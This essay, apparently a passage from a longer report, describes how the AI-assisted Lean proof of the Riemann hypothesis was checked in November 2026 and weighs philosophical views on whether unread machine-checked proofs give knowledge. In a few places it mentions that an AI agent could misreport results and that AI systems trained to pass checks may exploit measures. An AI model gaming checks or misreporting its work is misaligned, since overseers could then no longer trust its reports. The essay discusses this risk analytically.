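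At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof and answered all four of Buzzard's questions in its favour. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and reproduced the same export. The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked this export. According to Maier, however, the official kernel was still checking the complete export on the morning of 22 November, and the last stage of the main Comparator run was still in progress. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the difference has little bearing on the result because the kernel had already accepted every module separately and four other checkers had accepted the proof.

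One full Comparator run had also finished by then, on a consequence of the hypothesis called Robin's inequality. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, so that σ(12) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. Robin's inequality is that

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

for every n above 5,040, where e^γ is about 1.78. Mathematicians already knew that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to obtain the inequality in Lean. Anyone who can add up divisors can understand the result, and it would have been hard to derive from a badly wrong definition of the zeta function.

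The Riemann hypothesis is proved. So is the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, since the same checks covered all five theorems.

### What people, programs and AI agents did

Programs checked every logical step of the proof, and no person followed the argument from beginning to end. People had written and reviewed the formal statement before the proof existed. After the release, volunteers copied that statement into a separate file that imports only Mathlib, read the definitions by hand, and supplied computers large enough to run the checks. Programs compared the statement in that file with the one proved. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends roughly 100 gigabytes of memory for running Comparator on it.

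AI agents ran some of these programs. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as did Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, who started again from the published archive. Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the modules compiled and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

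An Anthropic product was therefore running tests on a proof that another Anthropic model had helped to find, and Claude had also written much of con-leche. An agent could run the wrong command or misreport a result. But Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof, with a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Rubinstein published his scripts. So anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the work without Claude, using nanoda or lean4lean, which are both older than con-leche.

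### A short statement that already existed

The formal statement was unusually easy to check. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in March 2025, twenty months before the release, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It fits on two lines of Lean. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The statement has to exclude the trivial zeros, because they don't have real part one half. It also excludes s = 1, but only as a precaution. In Lean every function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a value at 1, where the zeta function has no finite value. The assigned value isn't zero, so the hypothesis would mean the same without this exclusion. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and a reader can easily check that the code allows for this, because it writes the trivial zeros as −2(n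 + 1), which gives −2 when n is 0.

A reader still has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, but number theorists had reviewed that definition and proved other theorems with it. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines that hardly anyone has examined.

The generalised version shared some of these advantages. Loeffler and Stoll's project had already put Dirichlet L-functions into Mathlib, and the statements of all five theorems in the challenge file use only Mathlib's definitions. But the communities described only the classical statement as vetted in advance, and certified only that one. Readers had to confirm after the release that the other four theorems mean what their names suggest. Rubinstein wrote an explanation of why they do.

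The name can still mislead, because mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of L-functions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover. A published result that assumes the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions no longer needs the assumption, but one that assumes it for a broader family still does.

The problem's fame also helped, as dozens of people spent a weekend and a great deal of computing power testing the proof. Few of the papers in OpenAI's October release are likely to get the same attention, even though a complete formal proof of a minor theorem warrants just as much confidence once somebody has run the checks.

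### How mathematicians reacted

On the day of the release, most mathematicians who commented were hopeful but waited for the checks. That afternoon, the British mathematician Kit Yates stressed in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one, and that experts still had to confirm what the Lean theorem actually stated. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought that distilling its ideas would take years.

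Buzzard said that he was waiting for the Comparator run, although other tools had already confirmed the statement and checked the proof. Sutherland was less cautious, and told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". Before Alpöge admitted to the joke, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim itself.

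Few people doubted the hypothesis, but many had expected a proof to take longer. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

A week later, Yates no longer had any doubts. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he compared the news to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window had disappeared. He pointed out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. By then the complaints were mostly about the proof's length and obscurity. Landymore, for example, describes widespread doubt about the usefulness of AI proofs that people can't follow, but doesn't dispute the machine checks.

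### What people could explain by early December

Tao expected that understanding the proof would take some time, though he saw an advantage in having a human author to consult. On a first look, the argument appeared to use much of modern number theory, including the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to the study of symmetry.

Volunteers began by mapping the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes the rh-trim project, in which volunteers found that the final argument itself makes up only 6.6 percent of the code, though that is still more than a million lines. Most of the rest builds tools for the argument, including established theory that nobody had yet put into Lean. The volunteers hoped to shorten the proof by deleting code that the main theorems never use, but this removed only about 8 percent, and the trimmed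 version never compiled.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released two rewritten versions of the Lean proof. The compact version has about 76,000 lines of code. The other has about 300,000 and includes documentation for human readers. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer can build the new version in one or two hours.

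Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. After five hours, Comparator confirmed that it proves exactly the same five statements, and all six kernels accepted it. He ran Comparator without its sandbox, which his university's cluster doesn't allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The compact edition, which far more people could check for themselves, had now fully passed Buzzard's preferred test.

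Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Jay applies the original's ratio of code to prose, but uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages. Landymore's figure of 60,000 gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is a good guide to the length of a readable proof, because Sernau's team wrote the compact code to be short and may have put much more mathematics into each line.

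The most detailed written account so far is Rubinstein's working guide, which he drafted with Claude and two other AI systems. The first version, which appeared on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two estimates that rely on published theorems. Rubinstein then reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but the guide doesn't fully prove any of them. It shows how the last part of the argument fits together, but readers have to rely on the Lean code for the hard part.

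Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist at the university, talk about the proof.

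## Whether a machine check can give mathematicians knowledge

On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced full confidence in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had followed from beginning to end. The hypothesis is true and mathematicians now believe it, but a true belief isn't knowledge if it is only a lucky guess. Mathematicians know the theorem only if the machine check gives them a good enough reason to believe it. If it doesn't, they would have to wait for people to read the argument, and people would be the final arbiter by default.

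### Tymoczko's argument about experiment

A priori knowledge is knowledge whose justification is in some sense independent of experience, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* explains. Mathematicians traditionally claim this kind of knowledge, since nobody who follows Euclid's proof about primes has to measure or observe anything. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that they couldn't claim it for the four-colour theorem, which had a proof that relied on a computer. His argument has three premises:

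1. Mathematicians can know a theorem a priori only if someone can survey its proof, meaning go through it and check it.
2. Nobody can survey the whole proof of the four-colour theorem.
3. People who accept the theorem therefore rely on evidence that the computer and its program worked, and this evidence comes from experience.

Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians could know the four-color theorem only from experience, and that computers had brought experiments into mathematics. *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his remark that this knowledge "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments". His argument applies more strongly to the Riemann proof, because Appel and Haken could explain their strategy and left the cases to the computer, while most of the ideas in the Riemann proof are also buried in code.

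Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is only a way of finding out whether it is correct. The slides quote him as saying that without surveying, "we seem not to be able to verify that a proof is correct". An argument that nobody can read may still be a proof, just as a number that nobody has tested may still be prime. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends the same distinction and points out that making a proof formal often makes it harder to survey. The distinction answers Tymoczko's further claim that accepting the four-colour theorem changes the concept of proof. But mathematicians still have to verify the proof, and if they use a computer to do so, they depend on its working properly.

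Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that Tymoczko's reasoning would make much of traditional mathematics empirical too. Someone who does a long calculation by hand relies on their eyesight, their memory and the ink not changing. The four-colour proof itself required people to investigate about ten thousand neighbourhoods of countries by hand, as Paulson (2023) recalls in *When is a computer proof a proof?*. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and nobody seemed worried about mistakes in it.

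Long calculations by hand are also easy to get wrong. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, describe the paradox that spelling out an argument in more steps makes it more explicit but also gives errors more places to occur. If a careful person gets 999 steps in 1,000 right, and the mistakes are independent, a 1,000-step calculation has only a 37 percent chance of containing no mistake, and a 5,000-step calculation has less than a 1 percent chance. If trusting either a machine or a hand calculation depends on experience, running a well-tested program provides better evidence than having calculated carefully.

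Tymoczko's side can reply, with good reason, that a person who reads a proof uses their eyes to take in the reasoning but then sees for themselves that each step follows, while a person who reads "accepted" on a screen learns that the steps follow without seeing why. Detlefsen and Luker's comparison works best for routine calculation, where a person with a pencil doesn't see much of why the steps follow either. But the same difference separates the author of a theorem from everyone who cites it without reading the proof, and Tymoczko would presumably not say that everyone who cites it this way is doing an experiment.

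The word "experiment" also suggests that the result could have been different. Secco and Pereira (2017) relate the four-colour dispute to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. If a physicist repeats a measurement and gets a new value, the quantity being measured may have changed. If Lean's kernel accepted a file today and rejected it tomorrow, mathematicians would look for a fault in the computer and would not consider whether the mathematical facts had changed.

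Tymoczko was nevertheless right about how mathematicians would behave. Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians came to accept large computer proofs by asking for code that others could run and for extra data to test the calculations against. They see this as a shift towards the standards of the natural sciences. People know many things from experience with great confidence, so the shift doesn't imply that the theorems are doubtful. Swart (1980) defended calling these theorems a priori by arguing that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. But this applies the label to the theorem, whereas Tymoczko was asking how a particular person comes to know it.

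### Burge on memory, testimony and computers

Tyler Burge defended the stronger claim that someone who relies on a computer can still have a priori knowledge. His argument starts with memory. By the end of a long proof, a mathematician has to remember what they established at the beginning. If relying on memory added a premise about its reliability to their justification, nobody could have a priori knowledge of a theorem with a long proof. Burge holds that memory instead preserves the mathematician's original justification.

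Burge then argues that other people's word can do the same. As Malmgren (2006) summarises his view, if the speaker has a priori warrant for a belief and all goes well, the listener has a priori warrant for it too. The listener doesn't need reasons for trusting the speaker. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains this with Burge's distinction between justification, for which a person can cite reasons, and entitlement, for which they need not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later extended his account of testimony to computer-aided proof.

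The analogy between memory and testimony is disputed. *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2012) argues that it creates a tension in Burge's theory and should be given up. Remembering a proof connects two moments in one person's reasoning, but a speaker may be lying or confused, and the listener has no access to the speaker's reasoning.

The Riemann proof poses a further difficulty, because warrant can be preserved only if someone already has it. When Wiles told colleagues that he had repaired his proof, he understood the argument and could pass on his warrant. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of his proof. Claude may have produced every step, but it is disputed whether a language model can have warrant for a belief, and the kernel that checked the steps has no beliefs about primes. The kernel's designers understood its rules and could pass on their warrant for thinking that those rules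 lead only to true theorems, but they had no view about the Riemann hypothesis to pass on.

Breitner's checker con-leche makes it easier to see what a mathematician actually relies on. The reasoning has two premises:

1. If con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
2. Con-leche accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The two premises together imply the hypothesis. The first has a mathematical proof, which assumes a set theory and a computer that runs the program faithfully. The second is a report of what happened on Andrew Sutherland's computer on 20 November, which people could know only by observation. The conclusion therefore depends partly on experience, as Tymoczko would have said, but the experience is of one simple event that other people have repeated.

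Burge's entitlement can also lapse when there are reasons for doubt. Someone multiplying two numbers on a pocket calculator probably doesn't need an argument that it works. But after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, anyone who followed the news had a specific reason to ask whether a Lean proof exploited a bug. Volunteers answered that question for the Riemann proof by running several checkers and publishing the logs. Mathematicians who trust the result can cite those checks, so they don't need Burge's principle, even if it is right.

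### Hardwig on knowing through other people

Hardwig (1985) notes in *Epistemic Dependence* that people have to believe far more than they can investigate. Suppose A has good evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reason to think that A has investigated it properly. Hardwig argues that B's belief is then rational, even if B couldn't understand A's evidence. Refusing to rely on A would usually leave B with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

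Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that making the equipment and collecting the data had taken about 50 person-years each. One group then spent about 60 more person-years on a third of the analysis. Many authors wouldn't know how a given number in the paper was obtained, and the experimenters couldn't have done the theoretical work that gave the experiment much of its point. Hardwig suggests that either individuals can know things "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows the result although no single member does.

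Most people who used the classification of finite simple groups took its proof on trust. Someone who says that mathematicians couldn't know the Riemann hypothesis from a machine-checked proof they hadn't followed would also have to say that nearly everyone who cited the classification didn't know it was true.

However, Hardwig requires the chain to end with someone who has the necessary evidence, because an appeal to authority can't establish a claim by itself. Nobody in the chain for the Riemann proof grasps the argument, so the chain meets this requirement only if other evidence for the theorem's truth is enough, in which case it ends with Sutherland, Rubinstein and the others who ran the checks. The physics example supports this broader reading of "necessary evidence", since nobody there perceived a charmed particle directly. The physicists had photographs and computer output, which they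 had good reasons to think were reliable.

Hardwig also thinks a layperson should suspend belief, if they can, when experts disagree and neither side is clearly better qualified. Most mathematicians outside number theory are in that position with Mochizuki's papers. They can compare the reputations of the two sides but can't assess Corollary 3.12 themselves. A complete formal proof would give them evidence that didn't depend on choosing between experts.

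### Questioning a referee and rerunning a checker

A referee's approval is testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that taking someone's word is risky because speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly. Hardwig observes that laypeople therefore have to care about an expert's honesty and interests. Colleagues can worry less about these because they can test the expert's arguments directly.

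An editor can reduce the risk by asking a referee which sections they read closely, which they took on trust, and why a strange step works. The referee can also admit to being unsure. A referee who approves nonsense can lose their reputation for careful work, at least with the editor, who knows their name. Nobody can ask Lean's kernel whether a theorem seems suspiciously strong, and holding the kernel responsible for a mistake would be pointless, though its developers can be responsible for leaving a known fault in place.

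Another advantage of a checker's verdict is that other people can test it by repeating the check. A second referee's report doesn't test whether the first referee did what they said. If two people run the same version of a checker on the same file, they should get the same answer. If they don't, one of the computers is faulty or somebody has misreported the result, and a sceptic can find out which by running the checker again.

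Most mathematicians have not run any checker on the Riemann proof and rely on people who say that they have. This is still testimony, but about a much simpler matter. Sutherland reported that certain programs had accepted certain files, which others can believe without trusting his judgement of analytic number theory. If his report were false, any of several hundred thousand people with programming skills could have shown it. The compact edition makes such a test even easier.

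Trusting a checker differs in kind, as well as in degree, from trusting a referee, because the checker follows a public procedure that others can test without the help of whoever ran it first. Trusting a referee means relying on one person's judgement on one occasion, and questioning them only produces more of that judgement. Questioning a person is more useful when the doubt concerns meaning, such as whether a definition is the standard one, because rerunning the check would only show again that the proof is valid for the definition as written.

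### Fallis and the case for probabilistic evidence

If a machine check counts because it is reliable, other reliable methods might deserve to count too. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, presses this point with a test for prime numbers devised by Michael Rabin. To test n, one picks k smaller numbers at random and looks for a "witness", a number with a property that proves n is not prime. If n is composite (not prime), at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, so

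P(no witness among k picks, if n is composite) ≤ 1/4ᵏ.

With 15 random picks, the chance that a probabilistic primality test passes a composite number as prime is less than one in a billion. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, notes that a verdict of "composite" is always correct, while a verdict of "prime" may be wrong through bad luck.

The probability that a number which passes the test is composite also depends on how common primes are. Roughly one in 90 numbers with 40 digits is prime. A randomly chosen 40-digit number that passes 15 rounds therefore has at most a one in 12 million chance of being composite, and five more rounds reduce this to less than one in ten billion.

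Mathematicians don't accept the random test as a proof that n is prime, but they do accept trial division, dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For a 40-digit number this could take 10²⁰ divisions, and a mistake in any of them could make the result wrong. Fallis argues that the random test can be more reliable in practice, so wanting to avoid error can't explain why mathematicians reject it. Wanting to understand why n is prime can't explain it either, because trial division offers hardly any understanding.

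One remaining explanation is that a deductive proof guarantees its conclusion if people carry it out correctly, whereas the random test can fail even when people carry it out correctly. Fallis finds this unsatisfying because nobody can be sure they have carried out a long proof correctly. He concludes that there may be no good epistemic reason for the rule.

His argument matters for AI. If only the error rate counted, a language model that misjudged one proof in a billion would be as good a way to settle a theorem as a proof assistant. Mathematicians could then ask the model instead of writing formal proofs. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs a reason other than the error rate.

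### Easwaran's transferability test

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, proposes transferability as a standard for proofs. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert would become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps, without knowing how anyone produced them. An ordinary written proof is transferable even if its author is untrustworthy, because the reader can check that each step follows.

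The random prime test fails because the reader has to trust that the author picked the numbers at random. The author can publish the numbers, and the reader can confirm that none is a witness. But up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n are not witnesses, so a dishonest author could list a hundred of those. Fixing a public list in advance doesn't fully solve the problem, since an author who has some freedom over n could search for a composite number that passes.

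Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disputes this, arguing that Easwaran's definition is unsuitable and that random tests meet any suitable definition. An obvious defence of these tests is that readers can pick their own random numbers. Easwaran had already considered this defence, and he accepts that readers can reproduce the test this way, as scientists reproduce an experiment. But he thinks each reader then has new evidence, not the author's proof.

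Easwaran treated computer proofs as a borderline case because readers can inspect the program, run it and verify any part of the reasoning they choose, but don't go through the whole argument themselves. A formal proof in Lean does better than the four-colour programs of 1976 on the first half of his test, the ability to verify any part. Every step is in the file, so a sceptical expert can pick any lemma and work through it by hand, whether a person, Claude or a random search wrote the proof.

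The other half of the test requires that experts become convinced by considering the steps. Nobody can do this for the whole Riemann proof. Easwaran faced the same problem with the classification of finite simple groups. He allowed that every mathematician might have to accept parts of a very long proof on testimony, as long as there was "no particular step for which testimonial justification is essential". The Riemann proof meets that condition, so it is transferable in principle, but mathematicians have not acquired their knowledge of it by considering its steps, which transferability is supposed to make possible.

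A language model's verdict on a written proof doesn't meet the transferability condition. Easwaran's clearest example of a non-transferable method is a laboratory procedure that mixes strands of DNA to find out whether a network has a route that passes through every point exactly once. The procedure can be very accurate, but it is a chemical process, not a series of inferences that a reader could check. The calculations inside a language model aren't a series of such inferences either. A model that also writes out a formal proof gives readers something they can check without trusting the model, which is an advantage even if its verdicts alone are almost never wrong.

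This also partly answers Fallis, who assumed that whoever performs the random test does so honestly. Given Tao's warning about AI systems that exploit a measure, nobody should assume this of a system trained to pass checks. A method that depends on the author's honesty is therefore a poor way to judge AI output, however low its error rate is when people use it as intended.

Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on transferability, since they could learn more theorems by relaxing it. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, thinks the requirement is too strict, because some proofs that mathematicians reasonably accept contain mistakes that other experts could repair. He proposes a weaker standard, corrigibility. A formal proof that nobody understands has a weakness by that kind of standard, because if someone found that it depended on a fault in the kernel,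 a corrected checker would show where the argument broke, but people might not know how to repair it.

### Whether written proofs stand in for formal ones

Most logicians since the early twentieth century have held that a written proof is correct if someone could in principle expand it into a formal one. On this view, a referee who approves a paper is estimating whether a formal proof exists, and a machine check settles the question directly. But formal proofs are long and a single wrong symbol ruins them, so it is hard to see how a loose prose sketch could be a reliable sign that one exists.

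Jeremy Avigad defends the view by describing how mathematicians work. They divide arguments into lemmas they can check separately, reuse methods they know well, and test general claims on examples. These habits make it likely that an argument will survive a small slip in the prose. The formal projects on the Kepler conjecture and liquid vector spaces support him, because both found mistakes in the written proofs but neither found a fatal one.

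De Toffoli (2021) is more interested in what happens when experts can't tell a proof from a flawed imitation. In the summer of 1993, Andrew Wiles had an argument that had convinced excellent mathematicians but contained a gap. If only a genuine proof can justify belief, Wiles's belief was unjustified, even though he had done everything that could be expected of a careful mathematician. De Toffoli prefers an account in which an argument that later turns out to be wrong can still justify belief, provided that people share it in a form that lets others find and correct the error.

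Mathematicians have also accepted results well before anyone wrote out a full proof. Easwaran, following Fallis, gives the example of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel's published argument relied on the claim that one could carry out his proof of the first theorem inside a formal system. He didn't do this, and a complete proof appeared only decades later. His readers still had good grounds for accepting the theorem without a formal proof.

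Avigad explains what makes a proof correct, and De Toffoli explains when a person is entitled to rely on one, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Written proofs have their own value in giving people that entitlement, because readers can correct them and learn from them. That is no reason to let a reader's doubts overrule a formal proof on whether the theorem holds. A mathematician who can't follow the Riemann proof lacks one good reason to believe the hypothesis but can have others.

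### Who checked the checker

A more general argument for putting people last begins by asking why anyone trusts the checker:

1. A checker's verdict is worth something only if there is good reason to trust the checker.
2. If that reason is another machine's verdict, the same question arises about the other machine.
3. The series has to stop somewhere, and it stops with people who accepted some checker on their own judgement.

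The conclusion would be that people are the final arbiter after all.

Yu and Jia show how many layers a machine check depends on. Underneath the proof assistant are a compiler, an operating system and a processor, and each has failed at some time. A bug in Coq's kernel let false theorems through in the early 2010s, and in 1994 Intel's Pentium chip turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, demonstrated that a maliciously altered compiler could corrupt a program whose own code was correct.

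Each added check must itself be trusted, so the problem remains. In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed settling the four-colour theorem with a program that people had proved reliable, and having a proof-checking program check that proof too. Breitner has now built something close to this, but the official Lean kernel checked the proof about his checker. The specification raises a similar problem, and Lipton asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

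The premises are broadly right. People wrote the rules of Lean's logic, read the kernel's code, and decided that acceptance by several checkers was enough. They also chose the axioms. A mathematician who rejects the axiom of choice could agree that every checker worked correctly and still reject this proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because choosing a procedure is different from deciding each case. A chess federation can change the rules of chess, but it can't rule that a checkmate doesn't count because the loser is a respected grandmaster. When people adopt a procedure for good reasons, they agree in advance to accept its results, including ones they may not like.

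The argument also applies to referees. An editor trusts a referee because other experts recommend the referee, and trusts those experts for similar reasons. Hardwig says that checking one expert against others only extends a person's reliance on experts. If this regress disqualified machines from being the final arbiter, it would disqualify people too. In both cases, the regress ends when somebody judges something simple enough to be confident about. For a proof checker, this is a fixed set of rules and a fairly small program.

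Disagreements between people and checkers show which role people actually have. Mathematicians were right not to believe Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, even though two checkers had accepted it. But the file failed because people found a fault in the checking procedure, not because experts found the result implausible. Gopinathan showed that the fault behind the disproof also let the kernel accept a contradiction, which made the kernel unreliable for every theorem. If mathematicians had found no such fault and updated checkers had kept accepting the file, their disbelief alone would not have been a reason to reject it.

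People therefore keep the right to revise the checking procedure, but only for reasons that would apply to any theorem. They cannot reject a particular proof on the grounds that nobody has understood it, so the procedure is the final arbiter of whether a formal proof is valid.

A machine check cannot, however, settle whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Lean can prove that two definitions of the zeta function agree, and this may show a number theorist that an objection to one of them was mistaken. But what "the Riemann hypothesis" refers to depends on how mathematicians use the phrase. If they examined the definitions and agreed that Mathlib's two-line statement of the hypothesis expressed some other claim, running the checker again could not prove them wrong.

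## What is missing when nobody understands a proof

A machine check can establish that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do this. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem came more from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true than from doubts about whether it was.

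In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagined a computer called Pythiagora that instantly and infallibly reports whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought relying on it would be disastrous for mathematics, because proofs contain most of mathematical knowledge and theorems are more like their headlines. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Attempts to prove it produced sieve methods, which number theorists now use on many other problems. If Pythiagora had confirmed the conjecture at the start, mathematicians would have had much less reason to invent them.

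Thurston cared about what people understand, while Rav cared about the methods that proofs contain. If an AI system extracted a new method from a proof and applied it elsewhere without anyone understanding it, that would address much of Rav's concern but none of Thurston's.

### What a certificate leaves out

Someone who understands Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes gains more than the theorem. They can adapt the proof to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. Given any finite list of such primes, multiplying their product by 4 and subtracting 1 gives an odd number that also leaves remainder 3. Its prime factors can't all leave remainder 1, because then their product would too. At least one therefore leaves remainder 3, and that factor can't be on the list.

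The same argument fails for primes that leave remainder 1, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 although neither factor does. A reader therefore learns a method, a new theorem, and the fact about remainders that limits the method. Someone told only that there are infinitely many primes learns none of this.

A formal proof contains more than Pythiagora's answer, even if nobody has read it, because every step is in the file.

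| | Only the answer "true" | A formal proof nobody understands | A proof somebody understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable methods | None | Other formal proofs can use its lemmas | People can recognise where its ideas apply |
| Which assumptions matter | Unknown | Software can show where the proof uses each one | People can explain why the proof needs them |
| Generalisations | Only direct consequences | People or AI can change the statement and see which steps fail | People can predict which changes will work |
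| Teaching | The statement | The statement and a file to consult | The reasons |

Still, the methods in the file don't help a mathematician who doesn't know they are there. McBurnett checked all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and says he didn't understand any of them.

The certificate doesn't show whether the same method would work for the broader families of L-functions that Alpöge's theorems don't cover. Someone who understood the method might be able to tell.

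### Tao's stages and three results from one day

In his August essay, Tao builds a chain of stages, from generating a proof to putting it in the textbooks, by repeatedly revising what mathematicians should aim for. If they aim only for verified solutions, they could accumulate correct proofs that nobody understands, so he adds exposition. A readable proof can still have no effect on the field, so other mathematicians also have to digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.

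Tao expects AI to produce backlogs at every stage, as proofs arrive faster than people can verify them and verified proofs arrive faster than people can write them up. His rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even after formal verification, though he doesn't say that the theorem would be in doubt.

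On 20 November, Tao ranked three results by how well people had digested them. He put a result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University between the readable Euler proof and the Riemann code. It concerned whether a viscous fluid can develop a singularity when no outside force acts on it (the unforced Navier–Stokes equations). Its strategy was broadly clear: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao thought the paper was technically readable but still needed proper writing.

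Ranking the proofs by how well they had been verified would have given a different order. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that nobody had independently checked the unforced Navier–Stokes proof and that its numerical part was still unreleased, whereas several checkers had accepted the whole Riemann proof. Mathematicians had stronger evidence that the Riemann argument worked, even though they had a better idea of how the Navier–Stokes one was supposed to work.

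### Gamburd's case for human readers

Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, makes the most forceful case for having humans read proofs in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The paper responds to OpenAI's September proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations. Some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and as far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read all 166 pages.

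Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why a theorem is true, from a certificate, which only makes the theorem certain. For three centuries, mathematicians hardly needed the distinction because they became certain of a theorem by being shown why it held. He doesn't object to computers, since Appel, Haken and Hales used them and could still explain their strategies. Alpöge and Buckmaster had AI help with earlier work on fluids, and Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd worries about proofs so long and strange that nobody could follow them in a lifetime. He expected AI systems to produce them soon, because training rewards proofs that a checker accepts, whether or not people can read them.

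Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true, but the people who believe it cannot understand it and rely on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. Medieval articles of faith fit this description. Enlightenment thinkers cited mathematics as proof that people could do without such truths, since anyone with enough patience could follow Euclid. Gamburd argues that if journals publish revealed theorems, prize bodies reward them and researchers build on them, mathematics will have articles of faith again, with AI companies and their mathematicians as the clergy. He therefore wants the mathematical community not to accept such theorems.

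Mathematicians already use many theorems without checking the proofs. Gamburd responds to this point by comparing an unread proof to a promissory note. Somebody with the right training could redeem it by reading the proof, but nobody could do so if the proof were unreadable.

The Riemann proof arrived about two months after the events Gamburd describes, and looked like what he had predicted. But within five days, Luke Sernau's team had cut it to less than a hundredth of its length. The new version may still be very hard to read, but the cut shows that a long first proof is poor evidence that the theorem has no readable one. Gamburd also gives the companies too much authority over correctness, since anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks without them. His worry about explanation is harder to dismiss, because the team that shortened the proof worked at Anthropic and used Claude.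 Outsiders therefore depended on the company for the version they had the best chance of reading.

### Truth and understanding as separate aims

Someone could use Gamburd's essay to support either of two claims:

1. Mathematicians should not accept a theorem as true until somebody understands its proof.
2. Understanding is valuable in itself, so mathematicians lack something important without it, even when they know that the theorem is true.

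His arguments support the second claim much better than the first. He writes of the Navier–Stokes certificate that "we may believe the document", but complains that it gives nobody the experience of seeing why the theorem holds. Tao's word "incomplete" also fits the second claim, as does a September declaration signed by almost five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields Medalists. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, quotes the declaration's central argument that solving problems is only a tool and proxy for conceptual understanding.

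The first claim needs evidence that a machine check is too unreliable to establish a theorem without a human reading, and these arguments don't provide it. Accepting that claim would also prevent people from relying on the theorem while they waited for an explanation. The second claim gives them a reason to work on the explanation but not to stop using the theorem.

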